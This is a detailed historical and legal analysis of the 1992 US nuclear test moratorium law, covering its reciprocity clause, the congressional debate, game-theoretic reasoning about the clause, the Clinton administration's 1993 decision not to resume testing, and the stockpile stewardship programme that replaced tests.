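In his signing statement, Bush criticised the testing provision for making American tests depend on another country's actions instead of American security needs, and said he would seek new legislation to allow a modest number of tests. He lost the election in November and left office in January 1993, before the initial nine-month moratorium ended.

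## What the law said and how its reciprocity clause worked

The reciprocity clause, which Bush criticised for making American tests depend on another country's actions, is a single sentence near the end of section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992). The two pages before it set out how many tests the United States could hold before October 1996, for what purposes and after what delays. Section 507 sits between a rule on pay raises for federal employees and a provision of $5 million for a water supply project in Maine.

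### The rules for testing before October 1996

Subsection (a) of section 507 allows the government to pay for the test of a "nuclear explosive device" only if the test complies with the rest of the section. The rule covers money from "this Act or any other Act", for 1993 or any other fiscal year. It opens with the word "hereafter", so it stays in force until Congress repeals or changes it, whereas Congress had to renew the 1985 anti-satellite ban every year.

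Exon, one of its sponsors, seems not to have known this. When Johnston asked him whether he really wanted permanent legislation, Exon replied that an appropriations bill lasted only one year. Johnston corrected him. According to the Congressional Record, Exon then asked, "It carries for how long?" and only afterward remarked that no Congress can bind a later one.

Subsection (b) barred American underground tests after 30 September 1992 and before 1 July 1993, with no exceptions. The House moratorium and S. 2064 would both have ended early if Russia tested, but this nine-month halt would not have. The law's reciprocity clause applied only to the permanent ban that began in 1996.

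To hold any test after the halt, the president had to send a report by 1 March to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, in classified and unclassified versions. The report had to list the warheads that would remain in the stockpile on 30 September 1996, describe their safety features, and set out a plan for adding modern features wherever the benefits justified the cost. The president had to use that plan to work out the number and type of tests he needed, and then a schedule for holding them in Nevada.

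The laboratories could test only devices in which they had installed safety features under the plan, apart from the exceptions for reliability and for Britain. Subsection (h) limited modern safety features to the three that the SRAM-A missile lacked. Bryan objected that this list froze the technology as it stood in 1992. Watkins, the energy secretary, complained that the government could not use a test to investigate a fault discovered in an existing warhead. He was largely right, because the government could use only the single reliability test for that purpose.

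After Congress received the report, the president had to wait 90 days before testing, not counting days when either chamber was adjourned for more than three days. If Congress took no long recess, the wait for a report sent on 1 March 1993 would have ended on 30 May, a month before the halt ended. A president who reported on time could therefore test almost as soon as the halt was over. The only effect of a late report would be to delay his own test programme.

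During the 90 days, Congress could block the tests by passing a joint resolution. The law prescribed the wording, which began "The Congress disapproves the report of the President on nuclear weapons testing". Congress had to accept or reject the whole report and could not remove individual tests. Dodd hoped Congress would use this power freely, and Cheney called it a roadblock.

Both probably overrated it. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature, like a bill, and a president would be unlikely to sign one that rejected his own report. His opponents would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The section also contains no special procedure to force a vote, so a hostile committee could have blocked the resolution by not acting on it. The section refers only to whether Congress has "agreed to" the resolution, so someone might have argued that the president's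 signature was unnecessary. But in 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without presenting its own decision to the president.

The law allowed up to five tests in each of three reporting periods, and up to 15 in total over fiscal years 1993 to 1996. The first period ran from the end of the halt to 30 September 1994, and the next two were fiscal years 1995 and 1996. The overall limit was redundant because three periods of five tests make 15. A president could not carry unused tests into a later period.

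The law allowed one test in each period to check the reliability of a weapon that had not received new safety features. The president had to certify, within the first 60 days of the period, that the test was "vital to the national security interests of the United States", and Congress then had 60 days to disapprove it. He could also let Britain hold one test per period in Nevada if he judged it to be in the US national interest.

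The law expressly counted the British test towards the limit of five but had no such rule for the reliability test. Exon and Mitchell both told the Senate that a reliability test would count, and Cohen assumed the same when he calculated that only nine tests might remain for safety. On a literal reading, however, a president could have held five safety tests and a reliability test in each period, for a total of 18, though he would have had to defend that reading against the amendment's sponsors.

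The report also had to include a schedule for resuming testing talks with Russia and a plan for a multilateral test ban by 30 September 1996. American testing was to end on the same date, so the sponsors meant the national ban and the treaty to coincide. Congress could not oblige other governments to sign a treaty, and it asked the president only for a plan. Mitchell was confident that the US government would do all it could to make other countries stop testing, since its own tests would end in 1996 anyway.

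### How the exception entered the text

Subsection (f) of the amendment that Hatfield sent to the clerk on 3 August barred American underground tests after 30 September 1996, with no exception if another country tested. By contrast, the House amendments of the 1980s had all depended on Soviet restraint, and Kopetski's in June had depended on restraint by the former Soviet republics.

Exon told the Senate that testing would end in 1996 "provided Russia does not test beyond this date as well", but this first text did not yet contain such a condition. Perhaps the agreement of 31 July had included one and the drafters left it out. Exon may also have revised his remarks before the Record was printed, as senators are free to do. Mitchell, who had made the same deal, spoke that afternoon and described the end of testing without mentioning any exception.

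Johnston questioned the fixed date because it would also end safety tests. Cohen argued that the United States would lose its leverage over other countries. He compared the amendment to the nuclear freeze, a popular 1980s movement to stop both superpowers from adding weapons. A freeze would have prevented the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In Cohen's account, that deployment allowed the United States to negotiate the removal of the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe, and it then withdrew the Pershings. Bryan agreed that unilateral restraint would put no pressure on other countries.

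Cohen's example shows that a government can trade away a weapon it has, but only if it is willing to. Reagan had offered to give up the Pershings, whereas Scowcroft had told senators that the country would go on testing whatever other states did, so the tests were not a bargaining chip under Bush. Mitchell based his case for a deadline on this refusal. Cohen's argument was stronger for the years after 1996, when another president might want to bargain and would have nothing left to offer.

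Hatfield answered by changing his amendment. After the words that ended testing in 1996, he added "unless Russia conducts a nuclear test after this date, at which time the prohibition" would be lifted. He hoped this would at least partly satisfy Cohen. He also replaced "nuclear warheads" with "nuclear explosive devices" in the wording about safety tests, because the laboratories do not explode complete warheads in a test.

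Later in the debate, Cohen proposed to let the United States test again if the president certified that "another country" had tested and that the test harmed American security or threatened American non-proliferation aims. This exception covered tests by more countries than Hatfield's did, but it required the president to judge whether a foreign test mattered. Regardless of what other countries did, the president could also have resumed testing by certifying that he needed to install a modern safety feature.

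Hatfield adopted none of this. He made one more change at Cohen's request, deleting a phrase that would have ruled out new safety features for any warhead that already had one. He also cut the word "that," which the sentence needed, and the law still contains the ungrammatical sentence. When Johnston asked near the end whether the sponsors would listen to further concerns, Hatfield answered that they had already modified their language three times because of Cohen.

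Johnston put the letter from Watkins into the Record near the end of the debate, after Hatfield's last change. Watkins quoted the phrase about "nuclear warheads" that Hatfield had already replaced, so he was evidently answering the first draft. He complained that the fixed date ignored other countries' tests, and the exception for Russia addressed only part of that complaint. China was still testing and France had threatened to start again, but under Hatfield's wording, a test by either country would not have freed the United States to test.

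The exception in the amendment the Senate passed named only Russia, but people described the condition in different ways. Dodd told the Senate that American tests would end unless Russia "continues to test", which suggests a series of tests, although the text required only one. The League of Conservation Voters named the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics that had no test programme of its own. The House's spending bill had referred to the former Soviet Union.

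By 24 September, the phrase "a foreign state" had replaced the reference to Russia. The legislative history printed with the law shows that on that day the House accepted a Senate amendment with further changes, and the Senate then agreed to those changes. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill* treats the testing provision as the main business of the day and reports that the House approved it by 224 votes to 151. The new words therefore entered the text between 3 August and 24 September, most likely in the House amendment on the last day. The same article quotes a senior Republican who said the collider money was part of the reason the administration had dropped its opposition that day. This supports the usual explanation of why Bush signed, though the source was anonymous.

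The printed history does not explain why the wording changed. The broader phrase fully met Watkins's objection and used Cohen's "another country" without his certificate. It also avoided the question of which former Soviet republic counted, and it suited a law whose stated aim was to ban testing by everyone. Any of these reasons could have persuaded the negotiators.

| Version | Whose test counts | Who must certify it | Effect |
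|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetski amendment, June 1992 | Any former Soviet republic | The president | Ends a one-year halt |
| Hatfield's first text, 3 August | Nobody's | Nobody | The 1996 ban has no exception |
| Text the Senate passed, 3 August | Russia | Nobody | Ends the 1996 ban |
| Cohen's proposal, 3 August | Any other country | The president, who must also find that it harms American interests | Allows tests after 1996 |
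| Section 507(f) as enacted | Any foreign state | Nobody | Ends the 1996 ban |

The final text also fixed a flaw that could have made the exception useless. The Senate's version required an annual report before any test after July 1993, with no end date, but provided for no reports after 1996. If Russia had tested in 2000, the ban would have ended, but the president would still have needed a report under an expired procedure. The enacted version applies the reporting rules only to tests before 1 January 1997. After that date, if another country tests, the president has no further condition to meet under section 507.

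### Any state, any test, no certificate

The clause applied to a test by "a foreign state", so many governments could end the American ban. During the August debate, Reid listed 18 foreign states that had nuclear weapons, could assemble them quickly, or were reportedly trying to get them, including Argentina, Algeria and Libya. None of these three was a military rival whose tests would have forced the United States to respond in kind, but a test by any of them would have had the same legal effect as one by Russia.

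The clause applied to allies as well as rivals. France had its own test site in the Pacific, and a French test after September 1996 would have released the United States from the ban. Britain, however, tested only in Nevada and needed American permission. The law allowed that permission only during the periods covered by the annual reports, so Britain could not have ended the American ban by testing there after 1996.

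Congress could have named a few states whose tests mattered. William Crowe, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had suggested a moratorium that would last as long as Russia and France suspended their tests. A short list would have kept the ban in force if a country with little bearing on American security tested. But the countries that seem important when Congress writes a law may not be the ones that test later, and any list that omitted China would have revived Watkins's objection.

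The clause applies only if a foreign state conducts "a nuclear test". The section does not define this term, although it does define a modern safety feature. The clause sets no minimum yield and does not require the test to take place underground or to involve a weapon. India had described its 1974 explosion as peaceful, but a similar explosion after 1996 would almost certainly have counted. The missing definition matters for experiments so small that governments disagree about whether they are tests.

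Only a foreign test after 30 September 1996 could lift the permanent ban. Other states therefore had four years to finish a series of tests without freeing the United States to resume its own.

Under section 507(f), a foreign test ends the ban, and nobody has to certify that the test happened. The president does not have to present evidence, inform Congress or wait. By contrast, the anti-satellite ban of 1985 continued until the president certified a Soviet test, and Kopetski's amendment also required certification.

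Automatic release keeps the ban from staying in force after its condition has plainly been met. That could happen if a president had to certify that another country had tested, because he might hold back for diplomatic reasons, perhaps to avoid embarrassing an ally or revealing how he knew. But the law never requires a president to test, so one who does not want to test loses nothing when the ban ends. A certification requirement would mainly restrain a president who does want to test, by making him sign a specific claim before he acts.

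Without a required certificate, the executive branch would in practice decide whether an ambiguous event was a test. It has the seismic stations and intelligence agencies, and it also conducts American tests. A president eager to test could point to a doubtful signal and treat the ban as over. Congress could pass a law cutting off funds, but he could veto it, and courts generally avoid disputes of this kind. Certificates can be weak too. Under the conditional anti-satellite rule for 1985, Reagan certified his own good faith in negotiations. A certificate that a particular country had exploded a device on a particular day would be harder to abuse, because seismologists around the world could check it.

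A foreign test was also the only event that would end the ban. If the laboratories found a dangerous fault in an American warhead in 1997, they could not test a repair unless another country exploded a bomb, even though that explosion would have no connection with the fault. Cohen's proposal would have partly solved this by allowing further tests to install safety features. The sponsors thought the 15 tests would finish the safety work, and if they were wrong, Congress could pass another law.

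### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that promises not to test nuclear weapons has to persuade other governments that it will keep its word. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make such signals believable. A government can tie its hands, by ensuring that it will suffer a loss later if it breaks its word, or sink costs, by accepting a loss now that it will not recover whatever it does later.

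Fearon was writing about threats in international crises. A leader who publicly vows to defend an ally ties his hands, because voters may punish him if he backs down. He can also sink costs by mobilising troops, which he has to pay for even if no war follows. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although war is then more likely because it is harder for them to back down.

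The same distinction applies to promises of restraint. Suppose a future government would gain an amount *g* from a nuclear test and face a penalty *c* for breaking its promise. It will test if *g* is larger than *c*. Tying hands raises *c* and so makes a test less likely. If the government has already spent an amount *k* to show its good faith, that money is gone whether it tests or not, so *k* does not affect the decision. A sunk cost can only reveal what a government intends, on the reasoning that one that planned to test would not have spent the money.

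The nine-month halt was mostly a sunk cost. The government paid to keep the Nevada site ready without using it, and it would not get the time back if Russia and France ignored the gesture. Because Congress had imposed the halt on an administration that opposed it, foreign governments could infer that most of Congress wanted to stop testing, but they learned much less about what the president wanted.

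The ban after 1996 constrained the government, and the president more than Congress. In 1959, Eisenhower had freed himself to test by issuing a statement. Under section 507, a president who wanted to test before any foreign state did would have to publicly persuade both chambers to change the law, and a minority of senators could delay the vote with a filibuster. In this respect, a statute can bind a president more firmly than a treaty, because no president can repeal a statute alone. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

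Congress could free itself more easily, since, as Exon said, it could undo the law at any time with an ordinary majority and the president's signature. But loosening the ban would do diplomatic harm. In June 1996, when the Senate considered an amendment to relax it, the administration warned in a letter in the Congressional Record (1996) that states negotiating a test ban in Geneva might read the change as "signaling a possible U.S. intent to conduct a round of nuclear testing". In Fearon's terms this is a tied hand, because the government would suffer the harm only if it moved to break its word.

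Once a foreign state has tested, the reciprocity clause removes the legal part of the penalty for US testing. An unconditional promise not to test can be hard to believe. If Russia had resumed full-scale testing, a later Congress might well have repealed an absolute ban, and foreign governments would have expected it to. The exception for Russian tests therefore took away little that other governments could have relied on. It also gave Russia a reason not to test, because by testing it would lose the assurance that the Americans were bound by law.

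The words "a foreign state" conceded more than naming Russia alone would have. If a small, distant country had exploded its first device, Congress would have been less likely to repeal an absolute ban than if Russia had tested, so the clause gave up a restraint that might otherwise have held. The only arguments for the broader wording are that an important tester might be a country other than Russia, or that the wording won votes for the bill.

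### What happens after the first test

The ban does not return when the foreign state stops testing. Section 507(f) provides only that after a foreign test "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". Even if a state tested once and then signed a treaty never to test again, American law would still permit US tests until Congress passed a new ban.

In game theory, a player who responds permanently, by refusing to cooperate ever again once the other side cheats, is following a "grim trigger" strategy. The temporary response is part of "tit-for-tat," in which a player copies the other side's previous move and so resumes cooperating after the other side does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s with computer tournaments in which it beat more elaborate strategies.

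A permanent response is the stronger deterrent. In an example with common textbook payoffs, two states decide each year whether to test. Each gets 3 if both refrain and 1 if both test. If only one tests, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, so a patient state has a *d* close to 1.

Under a grim trigger, a state that always refrains receives a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If it tests, it gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every year after, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Refraining is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more. Under tit-for-tat, a state can test every other year and get 5, then 0, then 5, and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *d*²). Refraining is at least as good as this only when *d* is 2/3 or more. A state with a *d* of 0.6 would refrain if its rival's response was permanent but would be tempted to test if the response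 was temporary.

A permanent response, or grim trigger, leaves the two sides no way to restore a moratorium once deterrence fails. This matters because some governments will test whatever the United States does, and someone may mistake an earthquake for an explosion. Under tit-for-tat, the two sides can recover from a single test if one of them stops first and the other follows. Gorbachev's moratorium was easier to restore than either a law or a strict grim trigger, because he could extend it after an American test simply by announcing the extension.

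Section 507(f) also differs from a grim trigger because it does not require the United States to test. A grim trigger punishes defection automatically, and that threat deters the other player from defecting. A foreign test only gives the president permission to resume testing. A foreign government that expected him not to use that permission would have little to fear, and one that did fear an American response would have to guess what a future president would do, as it would without the law.

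This weakens the clause as a threat but also limits the harm from a mistake. If the ban ended because of a test that did not matter to American security, the president could continue the moratorium as a matter of policy. Eisenhower kept his own moratorium going in November 1958, when the Soviet Union broke his condition within a week. But the moratorium would then depend on the president alone, and his successor could end it without asking Congress.

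Congress could instead have lifted the ban temporarily. The law might have suspended it for a year after each foreign test and restored it if no other test followed, or allowed the United States one test for each foreign one. Such a rule would have needed a way to decide when the other state had stopped testing, and probably a certificate. Laboratories also take a long time to prepare a test, so they could have lost permission before they were ready. The permanent release was simpler because it depended only on whether a foreign state had tested.

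### An invented example

Invented figures, which are not estimates of what any country would have done, can illustrate the effect of counting every state's tests. Suppose that seven foreign states each have an independent 5 per cent chance of testing in a given year.

If only one rival's tests count, the ban has a 0.95 probability of surviving the year. If all seven rivals' tests count, the ban survives only if all seven refrain, which has a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. The chance that the ban ends within the year rises from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, although no single country has become more likely to test.

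The gap widens with time because the release is permanent. The ban has a 0.77 probability of surviving five years if one rival counts and 0.17 if all seven do. For ten years, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.03. On average, the ban lasts 19 full years before the year in which it ends if it depends on one rival, and 2.3 if it depends on seven states.

Governments do not decide independently whether to test. Reid had told the Senate that India and Pakistan feared each other and that if one tested, the other would probably follow. When tests cluster like this, more years pass without any, so the ban is more likely to survive than calculated. If each of the seven states has a 5 per cent risk of testing in a given year, the ban's chance of surviving that year must lie between 0.65, if no two ever test in the same year, and 0.95, if all seven always test in the same years, which is the same as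 with one rival.

The wider clause also gives the main rival less reason to give up tests to keep the Americans from testing, because another country's test could end the American ban anyway. If only the rival's tests count, it can be sure of keeping the ban in force by not testing. If six other states can also end the ban, the rival's decision not to test preserves it for a year with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, and for five years with a probability of only 0.21.

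Making the release temporary would change these results more than shortening the list of states. If all seven states still counted but each foreign test suspended the ban for only the following year, the ban would be in force about 70 per cent of the time in the long run. If the release were permanent and only one rival counted, the chance that the ban was still in force would start higher but keep falling, and after 14 years it would be below 50 per cent.

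## Why the 15 permitted tests were never held, 1993–1995

Before the United States could test again, the president had to send Congress a report, which section 507 required by 1 March 1993. Bush sent one on 19 January, his last full day in office. It contained no schedule for safety tests or for resuming talks with Russia, and no plan for a test ban by 1996, according to the White House's *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-19* (1993), the order that set up the new administration's review of testing. Bush had wanted to change the law, and he made little attempt in the report to carry it out.

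Bill Clinton had promised a test ban treaty during his campaign. On 12 February he told Congress that Bush's report failed most of the law's requirements and so had no bearing on whether tests could resume. Without that statement, someone might have argued that the report had already started the 90-day waiting period. Clinton promised a report of his own, but his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, did not sign the order for the review until 3 March, two days after the deadline. Lake gave the agencies until 29 March. A report sent that day could have allowed tests from the end of June, just as the halt expired, but the administration was still arguing into the summer.

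In his order, Lake asked the agencies whether the United States should observe a test ban if other nuclear powers kept testing, and whether it mattered which ones. Congress had answered a similar question a few months earlier by writing "a foreign state" into the reciprocity clause. He also asked how a treaty should define a nuclear test, a term the law had left undefined.

### What the laboratories wanted to test

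That spring the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons. Her staff were astonished when she did not agree at once, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2019) recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. She held a meeting where the laboratories had to defend their list in front of outsiders. These outsiders included von Hippel, Ray Kidder and Sidney Drell, whose estimates and findings senators had quoted in 1992, and James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy.

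One of the officials who presented the list later described it to von Hippel. The laboratories wanted to try the safer explosive in warheads for the Navy's missiles and to check one weapon of every type in the stockpile. They also wanted tests to develop designs that would be easier to manufacture and less sensitive to small faults, to fill gaps in their understanding of the physics, and to study the kind of device a new nuclear state might build.

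Much of this did not fit the law. It allowed three reliability tests, too few to check every type of weapon, and no tests for research into physics or foreign devices. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was the safer explosive for submarine missiles, which the Navy had already refused because of its weight. In *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, Gerald Marsh (1993) pointed out that the law allowed safety tests only for warheads that would stay in the active stockpile. A service therefore had to commit to deploying an improved warhead before the laboratories could test it.

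Kidder and von Hippel told O'Leary that they doubted the technical case for the tests. Drell supported the tests for a political reason. The Senate would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority, and he thought the administration could not get the laboratory directors' support without the tests. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test and argued that the United States might as well test too.

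O'Leary was not convinced. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, who directed Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the warheads' electronics, then said that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Von Hippel was recalling the remark 26 years later, but the government's later spending is consistent with his account.

### The dispute in the cabinet

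Most of the administration initially favoured the tests. The main opponent was Thomas Graham, the general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated arms treaties. Clinton had appointed nobody to lead the agency because the State Department hoped to absorb it, so Graham became acting director on inauguration day. The job gave him a seat on the National Security Council for arms control questions.

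Graham writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that every other national security agency wanted to hold the 15 tests and then sign a treaty. In February Robert Bell, the council's senior arms control official, suggested that the treaty should permit explosions of up to one kiloton, because monitors might miss anything smaller. Pentagon officials had similar ideas. Graham objected that states without nuclear weapons would regard such a treaty as no ban at all. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton May OK Resuming Underground Nuclear Tests* that Mitchell and other senators wrote to the White House opposing small tests, which they said "would send precisely the wrong signal".

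By the end of the spring the agencies had dropped the one-kiloton limit. They agreed instead on a ban that exempted experiments releasing no more energy than four pounds of explosive, about 1/500,000 of a kiloton. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also won an opening negotiating position that would let a state leave the treaty after ten years if it had doubts about its stockpile. Graham accepted both points so that he could concentrate on extending the halt.

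He opposed the 15 tests first because the military was not interested in the results. The safety improvements would have cost about $6 billion, and the services did not want to buy them. One of these improvements was a fire-resistant core for bombs assigned to aircraft that no longer stood on alert. He also expected American and British tests to lead Russia and France to resume testing, which would probably ruin the chance of making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent at the 1995 conference. And the administration was trying to persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which would be harder if the United States was promoting the usefulness of its own warheads.

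Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Les Aspin, now secretary of defence, answered that Congress had made a political deal for 15 tests in 1992 and that the administration should hold them. The law set 15 as a maximum, so holding none would not violate it. But Exon had made the tests a condition of supporting the amendment, and he and Nunn might have felt cheated if none were held. Graham understood that Lake later consulted both men and found that Congress would support a longer halt. If so, the people the sponsors had included the tests to satisfy no longer insisted on them.

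The cabinet-level officials met twice in May. At the first meeting, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the weapons the country's "crown jewels" and urged care. O'Leary annoyed Lake by asking for two more weeks to study the question. At the second meeting, she brought two laboratory experts, who said the stockpile would have no safety or reliability problems for at least ten years even if the government did nothing, and that they could probably deal with later problems without tests. Powell then said he would want tests only if the energy secretary told him she needed them. O'Leary and John Gibbons, the president's science adviser, sided with Graham. Christopher and Aspin did not change their minds, so Clinton had to decide.

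Other evidence supports the outline of this account. The Los Angeles Times reported that Clinton's top advisers met on a Friday without reaching a decision, when officials still expected him to allow limited tests. But von Hippel, who did not attend the cabinet meetings, heard that Powell had opposed O'Leary, whereas Graham remembers Powell deferring to her. Graham also made an error about China, writing that it had not tested for several years when it had tested in the spring of 1992. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* describes an archive of about 4,000 pages, but many related records are still closed.

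Congress may have mattered more than Graham's story suggests. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993) that the administration gave up a compromise plan for nine tests when it met opposition in Congress. Graham does not mention such a plan. Von Hippel thinks the laboratories would have struggled to get their tests by going over O'Leary's head, because both chambers had large Democratic majorities that favoured a test ban.

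### The pledge of July 1993

In *The President's Radio Address* of 3 July, Clinton (1993) extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests", and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. He said that US nuclear weapons were safe and reliable, and that although more tests could bring some improvements, they would undercut American efforts against proliferation and lead other countries to resume testing. If another nation did test, he would direct the Department of Energy to prepare for tests "while seeking approval to do so from Congress".

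The White House background paper *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) called this a "no first test" policy. The government also sent the text of the address to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the treaty talks would take place.

Clinton's condition resembled the reciprocity clause because a test by any country could meet it. But the clause concerned a ban that would begin only in 1996. In 1993 the law already let the president test if he met its reporting rules, so a foreign test would release him from his own promise but give him no new legal power.

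He also promised to order preparations and seek approval from Congress, which was more than the clause required. The law just gave Congress a chance to block his tests. However, only embarrassment prevented him from changing the pledge later.

### China tests, and the United States does not

By late August, American intelligence had found signs that China was preparing a test. Graham describes an early September meeting of the same senior officials, at which Lake asked whether they should now hold the 15 tests. After a silence, Aspin answered, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Christopher agreed, and nobody argued for testing. In May both men had wanted to hold the tests, but Clinton had since announced a different policy, and they defended it.

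Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, wrote to Gibbons to argue against resuming tests, making much the same case as Graham had in the spring. He also sent a message through an intermediary to Hu Side, the head of China's weapons laboratory, urging him not to go ahead. More than 20 governments made similar appeals.

China exploded the device at its Lop Nur site on 5 October. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), issued the same day, Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to prepare to be able to test in 1994, provided the administration met the law's reporting conditions that spring. He would decide later whether to test, after considering what tests would add to safety and reliability, how China and others had responded to the call for a global halt, how the treaty talks were going, and how American tests would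 affect non-proliferation.

Clinton ordered the preparations he had promised in July, but instead of also seeking approval for tests, as promised, he had officials begin consulting Congress. On 3 November he still wrote of "whether or not I decide to ask Congress" in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993).

In a declassified memorandum to Clinton (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026), an official, probably O'Leary, opposed even preparing to test, warning that it would delay the programme for maintaining warheads without tests. The official also recommended a prominent public statement in favour of the moratorium. The attribution to O'Leary is based on the library's *Declassified Documents China*, which lists a memorandum from the energy secretary about a coming Chinese test. The unanimity Graham remembers was therefore about whether to test, and officials could still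 disagree about whether to prepare.

No American test followed, mainly because the Chinese explosion had not changed the reasons for stopping. It provided no information about the condition of American warheads, and the Navy still did not want the safer explosive. Russia and France were still not testing, and an American test would probably have ended their moratoriums. Waiting was also easy because the law's timetable allowed no test before the following spring. Marsh had written in August that a French or Chinese test might technically free the United States to resume testing, but that doing so was unlikely to be politically feasible unless Russia tested.

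Clinton's pledge had failed as a deterrent at its first trial. China held seven more tests, the last in July 1996, and the American response to the first gave it little reason to stop. A firmer threat might not have worked either. The United States had already exploded more than 1,000 devices, and a few more would hardly have added to the danger China faced. China had conducted far fewer tests and could expect a treaty to prevent more, so it had reason to complete its testing quickly.

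The reciprocity clause also left Clinton free not to respond to a foreign test, which was more useful for keeping other countries in the moratorium. If he had committed to testing after any foreign test, a Chinese test could have set off a chain of tests by the United States, Russia, France and Britain 18 months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

Graham also writes that the law's sponsors replaced "Russia" with the broader phrase "a foreign state" as a concession to Bush's White House, which hoped that China would end the ban by testing after the 15 American tests were over. No published record confirms this, but it fits the timing of the change. China's test of October 1993 came three years too early to end the ban.

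### The extensions, and the end of British testing

Clinton extended the halt for another year in 1994, although China had broken his condition that other countries not test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration announced on 30 January 1995 that the halt would continue until a test ban treaty entered into force, assuming that states signed one by 30 September 1996. Graham remembers yearly renewals until 1996, but the 1995 announcement made them unnecessary. The announcement also made the halt depend on a treaty instead of other countries' tests, less than three months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference opened.

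The permitted tests expired unused, five at a time, between September 1994 and September 1996. Clinton never went ahead with a test programme, so Congress never had to vote on whether to block one.

Britain could not hold its tests either. Los Alamos and British scientists had prepared a test code-named Icecap for the spring of 1993. They planned to chill a missile warhead with dry ice to learn whether the cold of space affected its performance. Workers had drilled a hole eight feet wide and 1,600 feet deep and hung a rack of instruments in a tower above it, ready for the warhead, but they never lowered the rack.

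Britain tested only in Nevada, so Clinton ended British tests when he gave up American ones. Britain was the only country that the American halt effectively banned from testing. Schlesinger had wanted to protect the British tests, but Graham thought that neither Congress nor the laboratories would have accepted a test programme driven entirely by British needs.

### How stewardship replaces tests

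The bargain that von Hippel attributes to Narath became the stockpile stewardship programme. Victor Reis, a Pentagon research official who moved to the Department of Energy that year, developed it with the laboratories. Marsh traces the idea to a 1987 report in which Kidder recommended preparing to maintain warheads without tests, and to a 1988 law requiring the energy secretary to set up such a programme. Clinton ordered a plan in July 1993. A joint task force of the energy and defence departments delivered it on 19 August, and he approved it in the November directive.

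A nuclear test shows directly whether a warhead works. Under stewardship, scientists break that question into parts they can study without a nuclear explosion. The work starts with surveillance, in which technicians take weapons from the stockpile, examine their components, and fly some of the weapons on missiles or aircraft. Other specialists study how plutonium, explosives and plastics age and whether they damage one another.

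If an inspection reveals a flaw, the laboratories have to find out whether it matters. A warhead begins to work when ordinary explosive squeezes a hollow plutonium core. In hydrodynamic tests, scientists recreate this step by detonating the explosive around a core that cannot produce a nuclear explosion, often one made of another metal, and X-raying its changing shape. Since 1997 they have also held subcritical experiments in Nevada to see how plutonium behaves under such pressure. They use large lasers and electrical machines to produce some of the conditions of the later nuclear stages on a tiny scale.

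None of these experiments measures the yield of the complete weapon. Scientists estimate it with computer simulations, which they check against the results of more than 1,000 past tests. The 1993 directive ordered the laboratories to collect and preserve old test records because a simulation's predictions can be trusted only if it can reproduce past explosions. If the calculations show that a flaw matters, the laboratories can replace the part or increase the margin for error. They have increased the margin by injecting more tritium and deuterium, forms of hydrogen that boost the fission explosion, into the core just before it implodes.

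Each year the laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces assess whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. Congress made these assessments mandatory in the defence authorisation act for 2003. If the assessors found a fault they could not resolve, they would have to tell the president, who could then consider a test.

The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that no stockpile could stay safe and reliable without tests, and that Clinton had therefore in effect committed the country to unilateral disarmament. It cited Drell's 1990 panel as evidence. Marsh disagreed, because new designs had usually performed well in their first test, which suggested they could tolerate small manufacturing variations. He believed the country could keep its weapons reliable indefinitely if it preserved the necessary materials and staff, but he warned against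 making minor changes to the weapons during a test ban. The failure of the W52 had shown the danger of such changes.

The record so far supports Marsh. The annual reviews have continued to certify the weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that in 2024 the head of the agency that maintains them said the country had "no technical reasons" to test. This evidence is limited because only a nuclear explosion could directly prove a certification wrong. The laboratories also receive the money for the programme they are judging. But the same laboratories had insisted on tests for decades, and directors who found a serious fault would have strong professional reasons to report it.

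### What the laboratories received

When von Hippel arrived at the White House in September 1993, Bell was making the budget office give the Department of Energy's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, with wide freedom for the laboratories in spending it. The laboratory directors each named the facilities they considered essential to supporting a test ban. Los Alamos got a machine that takes X-ray films of an implosion from two angles, and Sandia got a microelectronics centre. Livermore got the most expensive project, the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, in which 192 lasers compress pellets of frozen hydrogen a few millimetres across. Some officials had considered Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and the project helped to keep it open.

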